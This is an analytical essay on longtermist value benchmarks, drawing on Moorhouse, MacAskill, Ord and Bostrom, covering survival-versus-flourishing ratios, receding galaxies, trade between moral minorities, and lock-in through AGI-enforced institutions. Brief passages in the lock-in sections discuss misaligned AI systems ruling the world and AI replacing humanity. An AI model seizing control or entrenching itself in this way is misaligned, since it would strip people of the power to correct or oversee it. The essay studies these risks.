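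1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24).

The essay gives the 0.48 and the average of about 0.03. The other figures in this table are arithmetic from the formula.

| Benchmark | Value | Chance of reaching half of it | Average future as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.08% | 3.1% |

A mostly-great future is therefore about twenty times less likely if we measure against the maximum than if we measure against the 99.9th percentile. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, for example by giving them a chance below 1%. By that standard, the toy model is fussy if we measure against the 99.99th percentile but not if we measure against the 99.9th.

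However, the model's result depends far more on multiplying the factors than on the choice of percentile. If the value of the future were the average of the five factors instead of their product, the 99.99th percentile would be about 0.92, and the chance of reaching half of it would be about 62% rather than 0.6%. Whether a good life or a good society resembles a product is a question about value, and someone who thinks that strengths can make up for weaknesses will conclude that mostly-great futures are much easier to reach.

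The toy model also uses one distribution both to set the benchmark and to estimate how easy a mostly-great future is to reach. The benchmark should cover all futures, including those in which people work hard to find out what is best and bring it about. But when Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how easy a mostly-great future is to reach, they set aside any such effort beyond today's level. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a determined effort that brings all five factors to 0.95. The resulting future would be worth 0.77, which becomes the 99.99th percentile and so the new benchmark. Because the benchmark is higher, the chance that an undirected future reaches half of it falls from 0.6% to 0.3%.

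### What humanity could do and what it might happen to do

The complacent civilisation could raise the value of its future from 10 to 100 by changing its habits. If the well-informed observer gives it a one in a thousand chance of changing them, the benchmark is 100 and its shortfall is 90%. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the benchmark is 10 and it has no shortfall. Its abilities are the same in both cases, but being more stubborn gives it a perfect score even though it makes the better future less likely.

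Actualism has the same problem, since a murderer's bad character makes the standard he is held to easier to meet. The problem is milder for Moorhouse and MacAskill, because a benchmark fixed in 2025 doesn't fall if people become more stubborn afterwards, though habits already settled by then can lower it.

On views that value the future in proportion to the resources people use well, the effect can be enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the affectable universe, the part that our actions could ever influence, contains 20 billion galaxies. On such a view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would reach one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, provided that the chance of using nearly all the galaxies ideally is at least one in ten thousand. If that chance were one in twenty thousand, and filling the Milky Way were the next best possibility and likely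 enough, the Milky Way society would be the benchmark and reach 100%.

So the definition limits how hard a best feasible future can be to reach. The percentile means that the well-informed observer must always give it a chance of about one in ten thousand. If the very best futures are less likely than that, the benchmark leaves them out, and success looks easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best futures are a narrow target, so they can't dismiss the possibility that the target is too narrow for their percentile.

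The distribution covers all futures, so the risk of extinction also affects the benchmark. Suppose that humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving and that the toy model describes what happens if it does. The best one in ten thousand of all futures is then the best one in a hundred of surviving futures, and the benchmark falls from 0.64 to 0.28. If the chance of survival were below one in ten thousand, and no future were worse than extinction, the 99.99th percentile would be extinction and we couldn't calculate a share of it. Taking the percentile only among surviving futures would avoid this but would change the definition.

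A percentile can also include good luck that nobody could have secured. Suppose plan X is right and the two blocs have a 2% chance of jointly committing to it. The well-informed observer knows that X is right, since this is an engineering fact and isn't chaotic, so a future worth 100 is well within the distribution. If no better future is likely enough, the benchmark is 100. The blocs would fall 30% short of it even if they chose the hedge, which was the best choice on their own evidence.

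Chaotic events can raise the benchmark further. For example, good weather during the launches might raise the result of plan X from 100 to 120. If the chance of good weather is one in a hundred, that future has a probability of 0.02%, so the benchmark becomes 120 even though no bloc can arrange the weather. If the chance were one in a thousand, the benchmark would stay at 100.

For these reasons, the share reached is a poor measure of how well people have acted. It is better suited to Moorhouse and MacAskill's purpose of estimating how far likely futures fall below very good ones. Using a percentile as the benchmark also excludes futures that depend on freak quantum events, which are a problem for anyone who uses the best possible future instead. Definitions of potential that rely on a probability cut-off miss any change in probability that doesn't cross it. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid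 this objection by keeping the benchmark fixed and looking for losses in the future's expected value, so a dictatorship with a 3% chance of escape appears as a fall from 100 to 3.

### A larger universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill recount that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose that in 1910 somebody who valued the future in proportion to resources had imagined a society that used a tenth of the known universe ideally. She would have said that this society achieved 10% of the value of the best feasible future. After the discovery, she would have said that the same society achieved less than one ten-billionth of that value.

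The distant galaxies existed before telescopes revealed them. If the observer of 1910 already gave humanity a good enough chance of reaching them, the benchmark had always included them, and her 10% had always been wrong. The discovery changed only her estimate of the benchmark.

Recalculating the benchmark after a success would understate the gain, because the success also improves the luckiest futures. If people permanently secured one of the five factors, fixing it at 1, the average value of the future would double from 1/32 to 1/16. The average would rise from 4.9% to 9.7% of the original benchmark, the 99.99th percentile of 0.64. If we recalculated that percentile from the other four factors, it would be 0.79, and the average would rise to only 7.9% of the new benchmark.

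A fixed benchmark also records permanent losses. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention views on which goods have an upper limit but bads count separately, so that no later good can fully make up for an atrocity. Suppose the benchmark is 100 and an atrocity subtracts 10. Even perfect conduct afterwards would then reach only 90% of the benchmark. Lowering the benchmark to 90 would hide the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is intellectually interesting but probably of little practical importance, since anyone with such a view should worry more about atrocities throughout the long-term future.

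Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves use the history of cosmology for another purpose, to argue against a simple way of combining moral views. Someone unsure which moral view is right might set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each view, then average the scores. With equal confidence in three views that give their common-sense utopia 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.533. But if this person learned that the universe is a billion times larger than she had thought, she would have to divide the first view's score for every project of known size by a billion. That view, on which size matters, would lose nearly all influence over her choices because the universe turned out to be larger, which they find absurd.

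The choice of method can change which option looks better. They compare a cautious option that very probably leads to common-sense utopia with a riskier one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. With the simple average, the riskier option is far worse than extinction. Equalising how widely each view's scores vary makes the two options almost equally attractive, and comparing the views in pairs makes the riskier option look much better. The footnote therefore defines a best feasible future relative to one moral view at a time. This gives a scale for measuring futures within a view, but we need a further argument before treating the full range of that scale as equally important on every view.

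### Survival and flourishing

The benchmark has its largest practical effect on the comparison between *surviving* and *flourishing*. MacAskill uses "surviving" for the chance S of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "flourishing" for F, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would gain (1 − S)F. Raising surviving futures to the benchmark would gain S(1 − F). The second problem is therefore larger than the first by a factor of

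S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F).

With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the ratio is 36, MacAskill's original figure. If the benchmark were half as high, the same future would have an F of 0.2 and the ratio would be 16. In the toy model, with S still at 0.8, the ratio would be about 57 with the benchmark at the 99.9th percentile, 78 at the 99.99th and 124 at the maximum.

The reason is easier to see if we write V for the value of the surviving future and B for the benchmark, so that F = V/B. The ratio is then

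(S / (1 − S)) × (B/V − 1).

Each time we raise the benchmark by the value of the surviving future, the ratio goes up by S/(1 − S), which is 4 in these examples. In MacAskill's more extreme cases, the ratio is 361 if S is 0.95 and F is 0.05, and 9,801 if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01.

MacAskill notes that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the whole risk of not surviving. This holds whatever the benchmark, because raising the chance of survival, S, from 80% to 100% multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.25, and so does making surviving futures a quarter better. If the benchmark were halved, the same improvement in the world would raise F from 20% to 25%. His comparison of percentage points, however, depends on the benchmark. One point of F is worth eight times as much as one point of S on his figures, but would be worth only four times as much if the benchmark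 were halved, because a point of F would then be a smaller improvement.

Someone who knows what two particular projects would achieve can therefore compare them without deciding where 100% is. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against prioritizing flourishing is that it may be hard to improve futures in which humanity survives. He concludes only that survival and flourishing are roughly similar in importance.

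Uncertainty about the benchmark tends to raise the ratio. Suppose that surviving futures are worth 10, the benchmark is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000, and S is 0.8. Removing the risk gains 2 either way, while reaching the benchmark gains 72 or 792, so the ratio is 36 or 396. The average gain from reaching the benchmark is 432, which is 216 times the gain from removing the risk. Averaging the two values of F, 10% and 1%, and putting the resulting 5.5% into the formula would be a mistake, because it gives a ratio of only 69. MacAskill points out more generally that the expected ratio may be well above a person's median estimate if very large ratios have a meaningful chance of being right.

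He also suggests that preventing extinction may be worth less than these figures imply. A world that only just avoids extinction is probably less well coordinated than one that was never in danger, so its future may be worse. If F were 10% in worlds that would survive anyway but 4% in worlds that people could save from extinction, removing the risk would gain 0.8% of the benchmark instead of 2%. The distance to the benchmark in the worlds that survive anyway would be 90 times this gain.

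In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put F, the expected value of the future given survival, below 1% of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10% after meeting some of the arguments about moral agreement and trade that he and Moorhouse went on to publish, and then revised it to between 5% and 10% after analysing them more closely. With S at 0.8, the ratio is above 396 if F is below 1%, 76 if it is 5% and 36 if it is 10%.

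### What a minority could obtain by trade

In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to share the correct moral view and act on it. They then consider what would happen if only a minority did, possibly as small as one person in a million, weighted by power. That would be about 8,000 people today if everyone had equal power.

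If this minority controlled a millionth of all resources, valued the future in proportion to resources and saw no value in what everyone else did, it could by itself reach only a millionth of the best feasible future. But other people might not want most of the resources it wants. Suppose the majority would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while the minority wants as many flourishing lives as possible anywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies, both get nearly everything they could hope for.

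Trade is another reason an agent's benchmark has to include how others would respond to its offers. If other people's plans are taken as fixed, the minority can reach a millionth. If it can offer them something they want in return for galaxies they hardly care about, it may reach almost 100%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make such bargains easier by finding acceptable terms and enforcing contracts that the parties would otherwise not trust.

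Small differences can leave less room for bargaining than large ones. Two groups that each want to devote the world to a different god may gain little from trading with each other, though either could reach a good bargain with environmentalists. The same problem arises between groups that want to use every galaxy for different purposes. Sometimes they can find a hybrid. For example, people who value happiness and people who value wisdom could agree on a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But if each group needs a very specific arrangement of matter, a compromise may give neither much more than its original share.

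The outcome then depends on how many others want the distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose preferences are roughly proportional to resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist of the right kind, such altruists would make up about 1% of the competitors for the galaxies. With equal shares and no useful compromises, they would achieve about 1% of the value of the best feasible future. To achieve half, they would have to make up about one in twenty of the whole population.

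Threats could leave everyone worse off. One group might threaten to create suffering unless another hands over resources, and might sometimes carry out the threat. If 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats and bads counted no more than goods, the loss would be at most 2 percentage points, because those resources would produce bads instead of goods. If bads counted a hundred times as much as goods, they would outweigh all the goods from the other 99% of resources, and the future would be worse than extinction.

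Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if threats remained a problem, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on only a narrow group of moral views. On these views, value has an upper limit, bads don't weigh very heavily, and the limit applies to goods minus bads. If threats could be prevented, the prospects would be good on most of the views they consider. The main exception is views on which the future's value is proportional to resources. A group with modest demands might need only a tiny share of the universe to get nearly everything it wants, so Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend making sure that such groups receive that share.

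They also identify several things that could prevent trade. If a few people hold all the power, there may be no one to bargain for the correct view. A majority might ban something that only a minority values, even though the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it. The timing of the bargain also matters. People who want a comfortable life might now give up their claim to distant galaxies in return for modest wealth. Once they are rich, they may want galaxies too, and the same bargaining procedure will give the minority less.

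### Aiming for the benchmark

Readers have questioned both the assumptions behind the benchmark and its use as a goal. In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued that future people would differ so much from us that we should expect the future to have zero value on average. The formula for survival and flourishing would then fail, because the ratio is undefined when F is zero. If F is negative, removing the risk of extinction makes things worse in expectation.

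Moorhouse answered that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because they were very unlikely or didn't matter. He then described several ways someone could still expect a great future. People might trust history to discover what is truly valuable, or to arrive at what they would value after ideal reflection. They might care mainly about their own corner of the universe, provided that nothing repugnant happened elsewhere. Or they might want things that others could provide using few resources. He thought the essays made these positions look less tenable than they first appear, but he didn't think they were doomed.

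In the same discussion, he contrasted people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. This disagreement can affect both ends of the scale. An outcome counts as extinction only if humanity has no morally valuable successor. If thriving AI systems replaced humanity, some people would therefore count the outcome as extinction and value it at 0, while others might think it close to the best feasible future.

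Another participant accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but objected to aiming for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. The participant preferred to see society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably moved to better ones. By the series' own account, people who aim for the island will probably miss it. So will people who improve the ship, but they will have made life better along the way. The participant compared this with arguments in Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, and asked whether the case for aiming at the island relied on a small chance of an enormous prize.

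Using a high benchmark to measure the future doesn't commit anyone to pursuing it directly, but someone who maximises expected value will do so if the benchmark is high enough relative to the chance of reaching it. Suppose a civilisation is headed for a future worth 10. Reliable reforms have a 90% chance of raising this to 20, while an attempt to reach the benchmark has a 2% chance of success and otherwise changes nothing. The reforms have an expected value of 19. If the benchmark is 100, the attempt has an expected value of only 11.8, so the reforms are better. If the benchmark is 1,000, the attempt has an expected value of 29.8 and is better than the reforms.

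The objection has less force against what MacAskill recommends. He thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and he thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision now. His more immediate goal is *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Such a society would probably have very little existential risk, many different moral views and careful ways of making major decisions.

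The two approaches could still recommend different reforms. The participant was willing to settle for a very good region, even if nobody ever reached the island. Suppose one set of reforms is certain to lead to a future worth 25 but rules out further improvement. Another leads to a society worth 20 that has a 10% chance of later reaching a future worth 100. The second has an expected value of 28, so it is the better choice, even though it has a 90% chance of leaving people with less than the first.

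## How delay and lock-in change what can still be achieved, 2021 to 2026

The society that might go on to a future worth 100 loses resources while it waits, as stars burn unused and distant galaxies move out of reach. People may also close off that future themselves, by accident or because somebody wants to prevent it. On current estimates, the physical losses are tiny compared with what people could lose through their own decisions.

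### Unused stars and receding galaxies

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that 10^10 people could live around each, for a total of 10^23 people at any time. If they lived for about 80 years, each second of delay would mean about 4 × 10^13 fewer lives. If computers simulated the people instead, he estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives per second.

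Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for haste. His reason is that any delay we could realistically cause or prevent is only years or decades long, compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. He wrote that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. We get ten million years by spreading the value of the future evenly over a billion years and taking 1%.

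The argument assumes that extra happy lives add value and that future lives count as much as present ones. Someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway has more reason to hurry, because people alive now may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom accepted that such a person would have to balance speed against safety.

Delay also reduces how far people can go. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so every year some galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the affectable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year on a scale that factors out the expansion of space. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five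 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | One in 5 billion |
| 1,000 years | One in 5 million, or 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but 55 galaxies out of 20 billion |

The thousand-year figure is calculated from the yearly rate, and the others are Ord's. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, but Ord had already argued in *The precipice* that whether to rush should depend on the relative loss. A year of preparation is worth it if it improves humanity's chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by more than one part in five billion.

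Suppose the value of the two blocs' future is proportional to the number of galaxies they can reach. If they spent a thousand years agreeing on how to proceed, the hedge would be worth 69.999986 instead of 70. If they spent a million years, it would be worth 69.986. The seizure lowers the value of the best achievable future to 40. By interpolation on Ord's model, a delay would have to last roughly three billion years to do as much damage. The world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* made later civilisation only 5% less valuable, but even that loss is as large as the loss from a delay of about 250 million years.

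If shrinking reach were the only loss from delay, a thousand years of negotiation would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the probability of a seizure by more than about one in two million.

Bostrom's wasted starlight would add to the loss, since a thousand years is one millionth of a billion years. But Ord thinks this waste could be insignificant too. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could harness this energy would lose little by letting stars burn. It might even do better by collecting resources early and using them much later, because computers could in principle do more with the same energy in a colder universe. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned this.

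All these figures depend on the standard cosmological model. Ord points out that if dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, behaves differently than the model assumes, there may be no limit to the number of reachable galaxies. Expansion could instead tear everything apart within a finite time, in which case waiting might be a serious mistake.

### Why early events might keep their effects

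Delay does this little harm only if people still have the same choices at the end of it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers how they might lose those choices. He is answering the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over a long enough time, except for extinction. He says an effect matters in the very long run only if it depends on which way history happened to go, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future in a direction we can predict.

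MacAskill doubts that extinction is a special case. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If we put both chances at 50% and treat them as independent, the chance that somebody would replace us is 75%. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and to value it highly we would have to think that humans would do better than their replacements. Someone willing to make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse to compare two human governments.

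*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman for Forethought, says that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and a much smaller set of possibilities has non-trivial probability afterwards. "Notable" and "much smaller" are matters of degree, so MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of persistent path dependence.

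Other writers use "lock-in" for much shorter periods. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by someone starting an organisation called Formation Research, applies it to features of the world, usually harmful ones, that stay stable for centuries or longer. A regime that lasted 500 years and left no lasting effects would be terrible for the people who lived under it. But on views that measure value by resources and time, it would reduce the value of the long-term future very little. The best achievable future would worsen much more if the regime left people with fewer possibilities after it ended.

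### More control and fewer surprises

History offers little evidence that anyone can control the distant future. Hitler intended his Reich to last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. MacAskill replies that history may be like a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, their successors had other ideas, or events surprised them. He thinks new technology could remove most of these causes, especially if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human can.

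One of his examples is a constitution that AGI enforces. A dominant government could train a system to understand the constitution and care about upholding it, give it control of the police and military, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions began to interpret the constitution differently, officials could reload the original and ask it, as if the Supreme Court could still consult James Madison.

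Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo and the army with copies. But it is unclear how much immortality alone would achieve. *AGI and Lock-in* reports a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years. This suggests that an immortal ruler would still need protection against coups and invasions. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

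AI could provide some of that protection by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. The rulers could also design the next generation. MacAskill thinks most new beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents may gain similar control over biological children. If citizens were certain never to rebel, the regime would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, people might ensure that their descendants shared their moral views, and so lose whatever moral progress comes from new generations thinking for themselves. Individuals could also lock in their own beliefs, as a zealot might by modifying his mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

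MacAskill also argues that fewer events would disrupt such plans. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, no new technology would upset the balance of power. Better forecasting would prevent mistakes, and a single dominant power would have no foreign rivals. Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defence remained much easier than attack. In the past, new weapons have always ended such periods. But if a group can defend a star system against any attacker, the first allocation of star systems may last more or less for ever, whether it was made by "finders keepers", by auction or by some principled but mistaken rule.

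MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, with most of the reduction coming from events other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, learning something that moved the probability of 100 from 50% to either 79% or 21% would cut the variance by about a third. That is a large change for one century, though much of the uncertainty would remain.

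### Ten years, then twenty

A ruler could secure the future in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. So the decisive moment could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

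Whether a regime can last for ever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose its leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last. Their chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 35%, and it goes to zero as the periods continue. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of surviving every period is about 81%, even if the periods never end. A regime can therefore last for ever without being invulnerable, provided its risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

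MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution might turn out to have achieved this. Their liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. Those values could last far longer if the United States leads in AI and builds them into institutions that AI enforces. Until that happens, the example shows only that values can persist for a few centuries.

### Institutions that last a million years

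*AGI and Lock-in* gives the more detailed case that such permanence is feasible. In the version Forethought published, the argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that people can align it, so that it reliably pursues the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers then set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

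Preserving the aims is the easiest part. If a computer stores something in three places and each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error, most of the copies will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. The method doesn't protect against errors that affect every copy at once, so the copies can't all be kept where one meteor could destroy them.

Keeping the AI systems faithful to the stored aims as they learn is harder. The institution could consult fresh copies that have had no chance to drift, and settle disputes by majority vote. Voting removes random drift just as it removes random errors. But it would not help if a good argument persuaded all the copies to change their minds.

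Finnveden and colleagues allow that moral reflection might eventually lead very different institutions to similar conclusions. In that case, only an institution that refused to reflect could keep whatever values it began with. It might forbid any reasoning that could change its aims, but new technologies would raise philosophical questions it had to answer, such as whether a copied mind has its own vote. It could also stop developing technology. That might work for millions of years on Earth, but it could leave the institution unable to escape when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

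They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and the argument about faithfulness less certain. Setting aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They make few claims about whether anyone will want this. They expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems may rule the world instead, so failure wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in.

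They also point out that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, society will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and over 99.99% after ten thousand. If the permanent state is the seizure, a thousand-year delay lowers the blocs' expected value by 19 through this risk, but by only 0.000014 through lost galaxies. Waiting therefore loses little only if people first reduce the chance that somebody will take over in the meantime. The yearly chance may well fall without such efforts, but nothing guarantees it.

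### A fixed benchmark and a renewed one

After the seizure, we can keep measuring the blocs' future, worth 30, against the earlier benchmark of 70, or we can update the benchmark to 40. Suppose the regime later entrenches its constitution so firmly that no future worth more than 30 is achievable.

| Moment | Best still achievable | Share of the renewed benchmark | Share of the fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
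| Before the seizure | 70 | 43% | 43% |
| After the seizure | 40 | 75% | 43% |
| After the regime secures its constitution | 30 | 100% | 43% |

The regime's score on the renewed benchmark rises steadily to 100%, but only because the regime has removed the alternatives. Any history will end at 100% by this measure, however badly it went, because when no choices are left, the best achievable future is the one that happened. A government could therefore get a high score by making improvement impossible.

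The fixed benchmark stays at 70 after the seizure, so the shortfall of 40 includes the loss the seizure caused. Reformers can gain only 10 of that before the regime secures its constitution, and nothing afterwards, so the benchmark can mislead someone living then about how much is still achievable. In the earlier comparison with survival, reaching 70 was worth 32, but after the seizure 24 of that can no longer be achieved. Someone choosing between the two problems then should compare the remaining 8 with the 6 gained by removing the risk of extinction.

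The choice of benchmark affects how much a reformer thinks is left to achieve, and therefore how much effort the cause seems to deserve. As before, which of two reforms is better doesn't depend on the benchmark.

It is possible to keep both records. The renewed benchmark fell by 30 at the seizure and by another 10 when the regime secured its constitution. These falls add up to the fixed shortfall of 40 and show when each part of the value was lost. In this example people's choices caused both, but in general some falls would come from bad luck.

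A fixed benchmark needs a starting date, and a date that is too early makes it absurd. Ord calculates that the volume we can affect is only about 2% of what something leaving here at the Big Bang could have reached, so a benchmark dated to the Big Bang would count about 98% of the opportunity as lost before anyone existed. He finds that original region less interesting because the time to use it has passed. Moorhouse and MacAskill's benchmark, which refers to the same future whatever happens later, avoids this problem if we date it to 2025. Dating it to 1925 instead would change the number of reachable galaxies by only one part in 50 million, but even a single day could matter a great deal for institutions if someone seized power on that day.

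### Fewer futures but higher estimates

The set of possible futures can only shrink over time, because each event rules out the histories in which it didn't happen. The best future still possible therefore can't improve, as Greaves assumed when she examined best-case value.

Our estimate of the best member can still rise, because we may discover possibilities that we hadn't recognised. Suppose engineers believe that spacecraft can travel long distances at no more than 10% of the speed of light, and after a million years they find a way to reach 20%. Reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, so they will think humanity can reach eight times as much as before, even though the delay has removed 0.02% of it. The faster ships had always been possible, so the estimate rose because the engineers learned how to build them, not because waiting created a new opportunity.

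That knowledge can be worth far more than the options lost while people acquire it. But a rising estimate of the best achievable future may hide a real loss. Suppose the blocs think the best future open to them is worth 100. They then permanently give up some options and, separately, discover that a remaining option is worth 150, so their estimate rises by 50. If one of the abandoned options was really worth 300, they have lost half of what they could have achieved and may never find out.

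A fixed benchmark doesn't solve this by itself, because people still have to estimate what was achievable at the chosen date. They can correct the estimate later, but only if someone is still researching it. In Secret Lock-in, Greaves's case of a dictatorship that only its inner circle knows is permanent, the regime would have a strong reason to prevent that research.

### Judging by the regime's own values

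People under a permanent regime may also judge the past by values the regime gave them. Suppose that by the values people held before the seizure, the regime's future is worth 30 and the hedge would have been worth 70. The regime then designs citizens who love obedience and dislike disagreement. By their values, the regime's future is worth 38 and the hedge would have been worth 20. The best future by their values is a slightly stricter regime, worth 40, which was achievable both before and after the seizure. They conclude that their society reaches 95% of the best achievable future.

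They would reach this figure whether the benchmark was fixed or renewed. Even a benchmark dated before the seizure wouldn't reveal the loss, because they would judge the old possibilities by their new values and see little to regret losing. They might even celebrate the seizure as a eucatastrophe.

Judging the future by the values people held at the starting date would make moral progress look like a loss, too. A society that had abolished slavery would still have to measure itself by slaveholders' standards. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes as though there is a correct moral view, but notes that an antirealist could instead appeal to the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. On either view, the founders' values and the designed citizens' values could both be mistaken.

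Citizens' love for a regime is no evidence that it is good if the regime would have made them love it either way. Their approval counts for more if they have heard serious criticism and could have changed their minds. MacAskill worries about dictators partly because they can avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. By the time citizens ask how well their society is doing, a regime may already have removed anyone who would disagree.

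### Aiming for a good position

If future people may know much more about what is valuable, it is risky to choose a final destination for them now. MacAskill (January 2026) complained in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that almost nobody had described a positive vision of what should follow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. His alternative to choosing a final destination is viatopia, a society able to find its own way to a near-best future.

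He objects to designing a utopia because earlier generations were confident in their utopias, many of which look dystopian to us. In the essay, on Forethought's site, he also rejects dealing with the most urgent problems as they arise without a larger picture of where society should go. The futurist Kevin Kelly called this approach "protopianism", and the philosopher Karl Popper called it "piecemeal engineering".

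Piecemeal reform is attractive when people can undo their mistakes, but lock-in may sometimes prevent this. For example, surveillance might be the quickest way to stop people from making biological weapons, but it would also help whoever controlled it to stay in power. Someone who considers only the urgent problem may overlook the options that the solution removes. But a defender of piecemeal reform can reply that lock-in is itself an urgent problem, and that Popper's approach leaves people free to work on it.

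A society is in a good position to guide itself only if it has both a high best-policy value and a good chance that people will use its options well. Before the seizure, the two blocs could have achieved a future worth 70, but they were likely to quarrel and get much less. MacAskill expects viatopia to be safe, keep many possible futures open, include a variety of moral views and make decisions carefully. He treats the "long reflection" that Ord recommended as one proposal for what viatopia might look like.

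These features can conflict. If many groups can settle distant stars as they please, one of them may seize everything or create great suffering. Preventing this requires rules that nobody can easily overturn. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But somebody has to choose those processes, and a mistake in that choice could be as permanent as a mistake about which future to aim for.

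One could also leave the outcome to competitive markets, with governments preventing monopolies and taxing harms to others. Nobody would then need to specify the best future in advance, but the result would depend on who had the money at the start. If star systems were auctioned, the richest bidders at the time might acquire nearly everything, and keep it indefinitely if defence is easy enough. People with most other moral views could then end up with very little, even though the market was open to them.

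In October 2025, MacAskill described how a society might reach viatopia gradually. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* presents this process, in which short periods of reflection extend into longer ones, as the hopeful counterpart of lock-in escape velocity. For example, ten years of protected debate might produce better institutions for the next twenty, and so on.

If each period of reflection carries a 10% risk of a takeover, the process has a 35% chance of lasting through ten periods, however good the debates are. The arithmetic is the same as for the leaders who want to stay in power, so the risk has to fall from one period to the next. This may be harder for a reflective society than for a dictator, who can reduce his risk by disarming everyone else. A society that wants to keep many views alive has to let the people who hold them keep some influence, and some of them may try to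 end the arrangement.

### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's list of ways to keep options open includes preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, slowing the explosive improvement of AI, and making "explicitly temporary commitments", which let people settle something for a limited time.

Suppose the two blocs could divide space permanently, creating a future worth 60. Or they could divide it for twenty years while they learn more about what each of them wants and which plan is right. If they then reach a better agreement, the future will be worth 90. If the talks fail, it will be worth 20. The temporary division has the higher expected value if the talks have more than a 57% chance of success, and with an 80% chance its expected value is 76. The advantage comes from what the blocs will learn, as in the earlier case for keeping land wild, but it depends just as much on their ability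 to negotiate again.

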